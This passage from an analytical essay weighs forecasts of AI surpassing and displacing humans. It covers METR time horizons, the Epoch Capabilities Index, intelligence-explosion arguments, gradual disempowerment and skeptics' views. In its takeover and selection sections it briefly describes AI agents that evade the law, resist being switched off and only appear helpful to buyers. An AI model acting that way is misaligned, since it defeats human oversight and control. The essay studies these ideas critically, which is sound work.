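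To find how long the tasks take people, METR collected more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, it paid professionals to work in the same computing environment as the AI models. On HCAST, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for working faster than others. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours, not two and a half. Kwa and colleagues preferred this average because it predicts AI performance better. They had no usable human time for 21 of the tasks and estimated those lengths themselves. On RE-Bench, the time was fixed at eight hours, and a model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

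The method excludes people's failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the professionals in the same way as for the models, with failures included, they got about 1.5 hours, even though METR had paid for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3 had a longer horizon, 110 minutes, by April 2025, but Kwa and colleagues reject the conclusion that it had overtaken skilled professionals, because the pay scheme gave people a reason to abandon hard tasks early and move on to more profitable ones. Still, because the method excludes failures, a horizon of eight hours means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take eight hours for a person who succeeds, and some skilled people would have failed at those tasks.

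### From successes and failures to a horizon

Each model attempts each task about eight times, with software that lets it run code and issue commands. METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure and fits a curve for the probability $p$ of success on a task that takes people a time $t$:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

This is a logistic regression, and it finds two numbers for each model. $h$ fixes the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and $\beta$ fixes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the two logarithms cancel and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. To read off the 80% horizon, one looks for the length at which $\sigma$ equals 0.8. That happens when its argument is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, which gives

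$$t_{80} = h\, e^{-1.39/\beta}$$

A hypothetical model with $h$ = 120 minutes and $\beta$ = 0.8 has an 80% horizon of 120 × $e^{-1.73}$, or 21 minutes. The curve gives it an 84% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 25% chance of completing an 8-hour one. Among real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a model that sometimes completes a long task can still be unreliable on tasks of moderate length.

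A model that solves one crossword will probably solve the next. METR therefore gives each task in a family of $n$ similar tasks a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so nine crosswords count as three tasks.

A model can consistently solve some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail others. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is for a particular model.

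### The trend and its revision

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. The later version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, which includes o3, gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a 3,300-fold increase, or between 11 and 12 doublings.

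Several checks suggest that the regularity isn't an accident of the method. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. When Kwa and colleagues dropped the very short tasks and fitted a line only to the models of 2023 to 2025, it also matched the earlier models. Their method also gave exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, an independent set of real software problems, but with a doubling time of only about 70 days. They suspect that this figure is too short, because it relied on other people's estimates of task length, which were too low for the easy tasks.

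They also trust the slope more than any single point on the line. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's measured horizon will be too long, but the slope will stay the same. As with errors in the brain estimate, the resulting delay is modest, about two years for a tenfold error at the original rate.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated how long the rest take. The growth rate also changed.

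| Models included in the fit | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is weaker confirmation than it looks, because METR reused the old horizons for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. In the second row, the estimates fell for old models and rose for new ones. Those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The models had not changed, and METR attributes most of the difference to the new choice of tasks and to random variation between runs. So the slope depends to some extent on which tasks are chosen. On both suites, though, growth has been faster since 2024 than over the whole period.

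When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on May 8, 2026, its suite had too few long tasks to measure the model precisely. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. METR needs enough tasks on both sides of the point where a model fails half the time to locate that point. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is long, but not how long, which is why the interval stretches much further upward than downward. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but timing even one person on a month-long task takes a month of a professional's work.

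### Many benchmarks in one score

METR's tasks are mostly about software, so it matters whether a broader measure shows the same thing. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of dozens of benchmarks, in subjects that include mathematics, general knowledge and writing. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who wanted to compare models that had never taken the same test. They assume that a model $m$ has a single level of capability $C_m$, that a benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$, and that

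$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\alpha_b$ expresses how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The formula resembles METR's, but METR fixes the difficulty of each task in advance by timing people. Here, a computer works out difficulties and capabilities together, from the models' scores alone.

An invented example shows how this links the tests. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 for both an easy and a hard benchmark, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

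- Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0.
- Model B scores 88% on the easy one, which puts its capability at 2.
- Model B also scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so the difficulty of that benchmark is 2.
- Model C has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 88%, so its capability is 4.

A and C have no test in common, but B's results put C four units above A. The formula also predicts that C would score 98% on the easy benchmark, where it would look barely better than any other good model. The index avoids this saturation by using a harder test to distinguish models once their scores on an easier one approach 100%, provided that enough models have taken both.

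Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They set zero at the difficulty of one old benchmark, since the units are arbitrary. Epoch AI rescales the result for its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the index uses each model's best score on a benchmark across different settings.

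A score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than a score of 130, and no point on the scale marks the human level. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* extends the method by adding human baselines. Ho and colleagues used METR's results to interpret the scores. Capability on their scale closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon ($R^2$ = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). By their conversion, a doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 0.19 units on their scale, or roughly four and a half points on the published index.

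A steady rise on this scale therefore corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had gained about 0.55 units a year, which they equate with the horizon doubling every four to five months. They extended the line to October 2028 and projected a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

Epoch AI later looked for a change of pace in the index between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit with one bend, the leading score rises by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. The fit relies on only 17 record-setting models, and the bend could lie anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. Epoch AI also didn't test whether a smoothly accelerating curve fits better than two straight lines. But in the same analysis, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in METR's data around October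 2024. This is some evidence that the speed-up isn't peculiar to METR's tasks, though the two measures aren't fully independent, since both draw on the same companies' models and the ECI includes coding benchmarks.

The index also depends on the assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues concede that this is false. In their results, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that includes images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

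### From 16 hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues chose a task of one working month, or about 167 hours, as the level to extrapolate to. They gave two reasons. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI which outperforms most knowledgeable people at tasks they have a month to complete would surpass people at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. And a month is roughly how long a new employee takes to learn enough about a company to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up the same background knowledge. (Ngo meant tasks of every kind, while METR's horizon covers software and research.)

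If Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, a working month of 167 hours is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. How long that takes depends on the doubling time. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates 3.6 months, and the original trend gives 7 months. The table repeats the calculation from both ends of the 95% interval.

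| Horizon in April 2026 | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 15 months (July 2027) | 30 months (October 2028) |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 12 months (April 2027) | 24 months (April 2028) |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 6 months (October 2026) | 11 months (March 2027) |

Kwa and colleagues put their central estimate for the crossing in mid-2029, but said it could come in 2027 or even late 2026 if the pace of 2024 and 2025 continued. The earliest of these dates has already passed, and METR could not have detected the crossing with the suite it used in May.

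Because so few doublings are left, an error in the starting point can shift the date about as much as an error in the doubling time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, moving the starting point from one end of its interval to the other shifts the date by about ten months. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months, with a starting point of 16 hours, shifts it by twelve.

The faster rate fits the recent record better. On the revised suite, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 6.6 hours a year later, which is below the bottom of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview. Going from 121 minutes to 16 hours in a year requires doubling about every four months. However, two models are weak evidence of a trend, and a spurt of one or two years could end before the next three doublings.

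All these dates are for a 50% success rate. An employer who needs work done correctly 80% of the time would look at the 80% horizon. If that remains four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, it will reach one month 2 to 2.6 doublings later, which adds seven to nine months at the faster rate and 14 to 18 months at the slower one.

### What people infer from the trend

Kwa and colleagues cautiously conclude that if the trend continues and carries over to real work, AI will within a few years do many software projects that now take a person a month. Those who expect supersession go further, and their best support is that a large gap in ability amounts to a short delay when growth is exponential. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, at very different levels. Suppose that in some field AI can only handle tasks a hundredth as long as in software. A hundredfold gap is 6.6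 doublings, so AI would reach any given horizon in that field about two years after software at the faster rate, and a little under four years after it at the slower one. On this reasoning, AI's poor performance in a field is a weak objection, because AI was also bad at software a few years earlier. This assumes that AI improves as fast in the lagging field as in software, but companies may have less reason to train models for that field, or no quick way to score the results.

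Many also expect time horizons to grow faster than the exponential. Kwa and colleagues think that AI will probably take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the later doublings. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, depends on such an acceleration. There is also a purely mathematical reason to expect one. An AI that could complete every task human experts can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds such a system, the curve must at some point have risen faster than exponentially.

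That argument is valid, but it assumes that such a system will exist, so it can't be evidence that one will. It does show that the dates in the table may not be the earliest consistent with the trend. People who already believe for other reasons that fully general AI is possible should expect the line to bend upward before such AI arrives. From this and the record since 2019, they conclude that machines will be able to do practically all the intellectual work people do at a computer, probably within years rather than decades.

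## Arguments for supersession that do not rely on curves

People expected machines to surpass and displace humanity long before there were capability curves to extend. In 1951, when only a few electronic computers existed, the mathematician Alan Turing gave a lecture called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, in which he considered what would follow if people could build machines that learn from experience. He thought the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would never die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

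His conclusion combines a claim about ability with a claim about displacement, but his points about immortality and conversation support only the claim about ability. Other writers have argued for each claim without plotting curves, so their arguments don't use the first four premises of the argument from curves.

### The last invention

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), gives the best-known argument that machines will far surpass human intelligence. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left people with no need to invent anything else.

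Good expected such a machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, as today's AI models in effect do, and he thought human survival depended on building one early. But he said it would be the last invention people need make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*). He had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that an explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. His argument is therefore about what machines could do, and it leaves open whether they would displace humanity.

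A machine whose designs are only better than human designs might produce its own equal and get no further. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills this gap in the argument in *The Singularity*. A machine that is better at design than any human can design something more intelligent than the best that humans can design. Since humans designed the machine itself, it can design something more intelligent than itself.

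The argument for an intelligence explosion would be convincing if one person had designed the machine, but thousands of people contribute to a leading AI model, using a great deal of computing power. A machine could outclass each of them and still fall short of what they achieve together. Running many copies of the machine might make up the shortfall, but the explosion would then depend on how many copies its owners can afford as well as how clever each one is.

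Good (1962) pointed out that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

### Chalmers's numbered premises

Chalmers also rewrote Good's argument as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" exceeds the most intelligent human in intelligence by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse.

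1. Unless something intervenes, there will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, there will soon be AI+, unless something intervenes.
3. Once there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, unless something intervenes.

It follows that there will be AI++ unless something intervenes. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. Chalmers calls possible obstacles defeaters, and he limits them to things that stop people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. Without this limit, anything that prevented AI++ would count as a defeater, and the conclusion would be trivially true.

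He gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, so people will eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

Several philosophers and scientists have denied that a computer could do what a brain does. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary program can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an artificial system could then use the same processes. John Searle argued that a simulated brain would not understand anything. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behavior alone, which is reasonable here because a machine could take someone's job without understanding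 anything. Evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence, which would weaken the argument from evolution. We can't tell from our own existence whether it did, because any species able to ask the question must already have evolved intelligence, however unlikely that was. But premise 1 depends less on the arguments from the brain and from evolution than it did in 2010, when Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades and thought the right algorithms were nowhere in sight.

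Premise 2 depends on how people first create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if it is easy to improve and the improvement yields more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because people can't produce a genius by getting better at it. Copying a brain isn't extendible either, since beyond a certain point a better copy is only more faithful. Machine learning, which is how companies build AI, looks extendible. Engineers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer, and in Go that was enough to take AlphaGo past the best human players.

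Premise 3 is the intelligence explosion, and it requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, on some scale where such percentages make sense. After $n$ generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of $1.1^n$, which passes 100 at the 49th generation. Now suppose that the gain halves each time, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total is

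$$1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times 1.0125 \times \dots \approx 1.21$$

so the machines never get more than about 21% above the starting point. Both sequences begin with the same 10% step, and nothing in the definition of an ultraintelligent machine determines which of them is right.

Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences in design ability seem to have large effects among people. He gives the example of Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing important. The comparison shows that talent matters for a given invention, but the next invention could still be harder than the last. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) rejects the growth assumptions behind the explosion as scientifically implausible.

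All three premises also treat intelligence as a single quantity. Chalmers defines AI, AI+ and AI++ in his paper, although a complaint published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, said he had refused to do so in a talk. The definitions are useful only if one can rank people, mice and machines on the same scale, so he also offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on general intelligence. It requires one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create still better ones. Improving that ability must also improve others, such as the ability to do science or wage war. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how closely these abilities are connected. The gap that METR found between software and operating a computer by sight is one sign that the connection can be weak.

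### Whether human ability is a ceiling

Chalmers argues that machines that match people could go much further, because it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the upper limit of intelligence. The human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on the energy in food, and neither constraint applies to a data center.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) compares AIs with humans on speed and reproduction. Microprocessors operate a million to a billion times faster than neurons. If a machine thought a million times faster than a person, it would have the equivalent of 11 days to consider each second of a conversation. It could also copy itself perfectly, whereas people need nine months to produce a child and about 20 years to educate one.

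The figure of 11 days overstates the computer's speed advantage, because a computer may need a huge number of operations to match one step in a brain, where billions of neurons work at once. Good saw this difficulty in 1965. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* quotes him as saying that computers would probably pulse about a million times faster than the brain, but that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to do an enormous number of things in parallel. The advantage machines have in being easy to copy is more certain, and it alone could let a population of them surpass any human organization.

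These are good reasons to think there is generally room to improve on human performance, but the amount varies by task. Tic-tac-toe has none, since an attentive adult already plays perfectly. Forecasting the weather a month ahead may have little, because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until they swamp the forecast, however clever the forecaster. The case for expecting machines to take control depends on there being plenty of room in persuasion, strategy and engineering. Chalmers's point about evolution makes this likely but doesn't show how large the advantage would be.

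### From cleverer machines to displaced people

Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* made an argument that machines would displace humanity almost a century before Turing's lecture. *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed it in June 1863 under the pseudonym "Cellarius". Turing was thinking of Butler's later novel *Erewhon* when he spoke of machines taking control.

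Butler, who was at least half joking, applied Darwin's new theory to machinery. He argued that machines had developed from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern* far faster than any animal had evolved, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to one day serve machines as intellect serves us. Humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler wrote that this outcome was "simply a question of time" and called for the destruction of every machine. He added that if people could not do this, it proved they were already enslaved.

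The last step does not follow, since we cannot give up wheat either, and wheat does not rule us. Butler also expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. He was therefore predicting that people would lose control but go on living, perhaps in greater comfort than before. The machines' need for people would end, and the protection with it, once machines could build and maintain other machines. The modern arguments depend on this point.

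Hendrycks turned Butler's comparison into an argument with explicit conditions. Natural selection occurs, even without genes or DNA, wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies build many different ones, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that sell. Hendrycks then argues that selection favors selfish systems, by which he means systems whose behavior spreads their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it.

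Suppose one firm tells its AI agents never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agents not to get caught. The competitor's agents have more options, so they will tend to earn more, and other firms will copy them. An agent that is awkward to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. As firms compete, they also hand more decisions to their agents and check fewer of those decisions, because checking is slow.

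Even a small advantage adds up over enough generations. Imagine that the ruthless design makes up 1% of all agents and spreads 20% faster per generation than the law-abiding one. The ratio of ruthless to law-abiding agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each time, so the ruthless design becomes the majority in the 26th generation. With human generations of 25 years, that would take 650 years. If a new generation of AI appears every three months, it takes six and a half. (The figures are invented, but they show why Hendrycks counts generations instead of years.)

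The three conditions establish less than his title suggests, because they don't determine which traits spread. When people bred dogs from wolves, for example, they selected for obedience. Selection should favor obedience in AI too, as long as customers choose which systems to copy and prefer obedient ones. Hendrycks has a good reply. Customers reward whatever looks useful, so if they can't tell a helpful system from one that only appears helpful, they will select for the appearance. He also notes that developers gave up the readable rules of programs like Deep Blue for neural networks that nobody fully understands, because the networks performed better. That shows that buyers will accept AI they can't inspect, but not that they will accept AI that disobeys them. The argument therefore depends on how well people can check what AI does and on whether they continue to control the selection.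 Hendrycks agrees that global coordination could stop the process.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. On its account, economies and governments serve ordinary people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues consider the second reason more important, and easy to overlook because institutions have always depended on people.

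Around 60% of US output goes to pay for labor, a share that has held roughly steady for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies produce what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because their work is useful. If AI does the work instead, the money goes to whoever owns the AI, and companies produce what those owners want.

A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. It also depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. AI could replace both the tax base and the soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so have less need to bargain with their citizens.

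Culture has had a similar safeguard. A belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can invent, spread and preserve ideas without human help, that limit no longer applies.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another may only move the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them. Companies grown rich on AI could also use their wealth to influence the state. Nobody needs to plan any of this, because each company and government hands work to AI to avoid falling behind.

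Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs, which could end in extinction.

The most doubtful step in the argument is the inference that institutions will stop serving people once they can do without them. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies pay them pensions, partly because they vote. Norway remains a democracy even though its large oil revenues make the government less dependent on taxing its citizens. So people's deliberate control over institutions, such as through voting, can survive when those institutions depend on them less. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and pensioners live among workers who expect to draw pensions themselves. Neither case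 shows what would happen if almost everyone became dispensable at once.

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, and that they overlook the effects of what people expect. A rumor that a bank is failing can bring down a healthy bank, because depositors act on what they believe. In the same way, an expectation that AI will displace people could set off strikes, bans or open conflict well before it does. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this when they argue that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. But that holds only while some competitors are free to carry on. A rule that binds all of them puts nobody at a disadvantage. (Those who regard AI as a normal technology doubt that companies and governments will hand over so much authority in the first place.)

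### Whether to welcome successors

Some people who expect machines to replace us do not mind. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec described intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, who would inherit the world while their parents faded away. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of AI that learns by trial and error, holds a similar view. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable for four reasons: no government or organization runs the world on behalf of all humanity, so nobody can stop it; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and the most intelligent beings gain resources and power over time.

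The argument depends mostly on the last of these claims. The claim fits the relationship between species. Hendrycks points out that the survival of tigers and gorillas now depends on people, who are physically much weaker. It fits relationships among people less well, since the cleverest seldom rule, and laws, property and armies count for more. Sutton would need to show that machines will be to us what we are to gorillas, rather than what a brilliant employee is to an employer. He also includes enhanced humans among the possible successors, so he is claiming that either machines or enhanced humans will inevitably take over, which is a weaker claim than that machines will.

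Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming the change. He sees it as one of the great transitions of the universe, from dust to stars and planets, then to life, and now to designed beings. In *The future of AI*, he recommends that we embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that we can choose whether to regard the machines as our offspring. Patel replied that kinship is little reassurance, since Nazis were human too and nobody would be comfortable handing the future to them. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can prevent it.

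Chalmers leaves open whether the replacement of people would be good. It would be bad for people, but someone who thinks that more intelligent and complex lives are worth more might judge it good overall. Hendrycks considers this view dangerous. He argues that evolution favors whatever spreads, which need not be good even for the AI systems, since they could end up in permanent conflict with each other. He adds that even someone who wants machines to fill the cosmos should not hurry, because a careless start could ruin everything, while a delay would put at most a few galaxies a year out of reach.

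Bill Joy (2000), a computer scientist and cofounder of Sun Microsystems, reacted to the same prospect with alarm in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He dated his unease to the day he met Kurzweil in 1998. Joy feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would make humans an endangered species, and he wanted researchers to give up work on technologies that can copy themselves. Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that these technologies were inevitable, and proposed ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

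Joy and Sutton thus disagree about whether humanity should go ahead and about whether it can decide not to. Chalmers thinks that if anything prevents an intelligence explosion, it will most likely be a decision not to go ahead. But when he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government wouldn't impose one, because a foreign power might then get there first. Hendrycks and Kulveit describe the same competitive pressure. If it is as strong as they think, individual companies and countries can't stop supersession, but a binding agreement among them still could.

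### Why the arguments give no date

Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI, and Butler named no date. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but his argument doesn't imply this, and its conclusion would still have followed if the machine had taken until 2300.

Putting a date on such an argument usually requires a curve. In an essay of 1996 that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work. Once AI does the work, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the total comes to

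$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

after which speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. But the doubling every two years is an extrapolation from the history of computer chips. Yudkowsky also relied on hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, and later marked the essay as obsolete.

He now rejects such forecasts, although he is more certain than ever of the outcome. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that companies train AI without being able to choose its goals, and that a superintelligence with goals of its own would wipe us out in pursuing them. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's website, explains why they leave out curves. They accept that a line which has been straight for years will often stay straight for another year or two, but they object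 that nobody knows what a given height on the line will mean in practice. For example, perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts text, can fall along a straight line. Yet no one could have calculated how low it had to go before a model played chess at a given level without building the model, and the same applies to the level at which AI could kill everyone.

This is an objection to premise 4, and its strength depends on what the chart measures. It is strongest against charts of perplexity and training computation, which have no everyday meaning. Time horizons are easier to interpret, because an eight-hour horizon at least refers to tasks that take a skilled person a working day. But nobody knows how long a skilled person would need to take control of a country, or whether the length of that task is what makes it difficult.

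Forecasters reply that people have to act on some estimate. A government that puts off safety rules for ten years is assuming it has ten years, whether or not it says so. If it refuses to extrapolate, it has to rely on intuition, and experts' intuitions about AI have often been confident and wrong, whereas others can at least check the assumptions behind an extrapolation.

Forecasters can also point out that uncertainty about the level at which AI becomes dangerous, like uncertainty about the brain's computing power, changes the date only modestly while growth is exponential. If the dangerous level could be anywhere between a time horizon of one working month and a thousand working months, the earliest and latest dates would be three to six years apart at the rates METR has measured. This answer holds if the horizon keeps growing at such rates and the dangerous ability comes with the ability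 to do longer tasks. It fails if the dangerous ability depends on something the chart doesn't track, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect. They are right to distrust anyone who names a specific year, though a wide range of dates is still better than none, as the forecasters argue.

Without a curve, these arguments support only conditional conclusions. If gains in intelligence don't shrink too quickly from one generation to the next, and nobody stops the process, machines will eventually far surpass people. If institutions serve people largely because they need people, then people will be in danger of losing control once machines can do their work more cheaply, whenever that happens. Someone who accepted all of this in 1863, when Butler called the outcome a question of time, could still have been right to expect that neither they nor their grandchildren would live to see it.

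## The view that growth will level off

Many skeptics reject premise 3, that growth will hold until the projected date. They think today's exponential growth is the early part of a sigmoid, which may level off before AI matches humans at most kinds of work.

### Why growth slows

The broadest case comes from Theodore Modis, the physicist who accused Kurzweil of choosing milestones to fit a curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that every natural process that looks exponential eventually turns out to be a sigmoid. If someone puts rabbits in a fenced field, their numbers at first grow faster and faster, because more rabbits have more young. Later the grass runs short and growth slows. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth of a quantity $y$ depends both on how much there already is and on how much room is left below a ceiling $L$:

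$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r\,y\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right)$$

where $r$ is the early growth rate. The slowdown can take a long time to show. An exponential fits the total output of American oil wells about as well as a sigmoid does from 1859 to 1951, and only after that do the two curves separate.

Fitting a sigmoid to past growth has a mixed record as a forecasting method. Modis fitted one to data up to 1988 and projected that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths in the United States, when others feared that it threatened humanity's survival. The next ten years of data matched his projection. But he also concluded that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, and more than 90% of Americans are now online.

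Modis also argues that an exponential trend has typically reached 7 to 13% of its ceiling by the time it has a serious impact on society, so the ceiling is 7 to 14 times the level at that point. Applied to the 110-minute time horizon that xAI's Grok 4 had in July 2025, this rule puts the ceiling between 13 and 26 hours. Nine months later, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours or more, and applying the rule to 16 hours gives a ceiling of 112 to 224 hours. The rule can't establish where the ceiling is, because nobody knows which year to apply it to, and Modis himself calls the moment of serious impact subjective.

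In a 2011 article, Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a reason more specific to AI. They argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the "complexity brake" and expected it to slow progress toward understanding human thought. This was a good objection to Kurzweil, who expected the software for AI to come largely from studying the brain. It is weaker against forecasts based on machine learning, which has advanced without anyone understanding how people think.

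In his 2017 paper *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh quotes Allen and Greaves and adds his own arguments. AI methods have usually improved quickly at first, then stalled once the easy gains were gone, and further tuning did not help. Some problems also become harder faster than computers improve. If each extra stop on a delivery route doubled the work of finding the best route, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more stops. Programs often get around this by finding a good route instead of the best one, but Walsh replies that some problems are too hard even to approximate well.

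Walsh nevertheless expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He denied only that they would then improve themselves at a runaway rate. Someone could accept all his arguments and still expect AI to supersede humanity, because diminishing returns count against this only if they set in below the level at which machines can replace people.

### Limits on chips, power and data

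The growth of AI also depends on inputs that are hard to expand. Making more chips requires new factories, and running the chips requires power stations and grid connections that take years to build. Training requires text, and people have written a limited amount of it.

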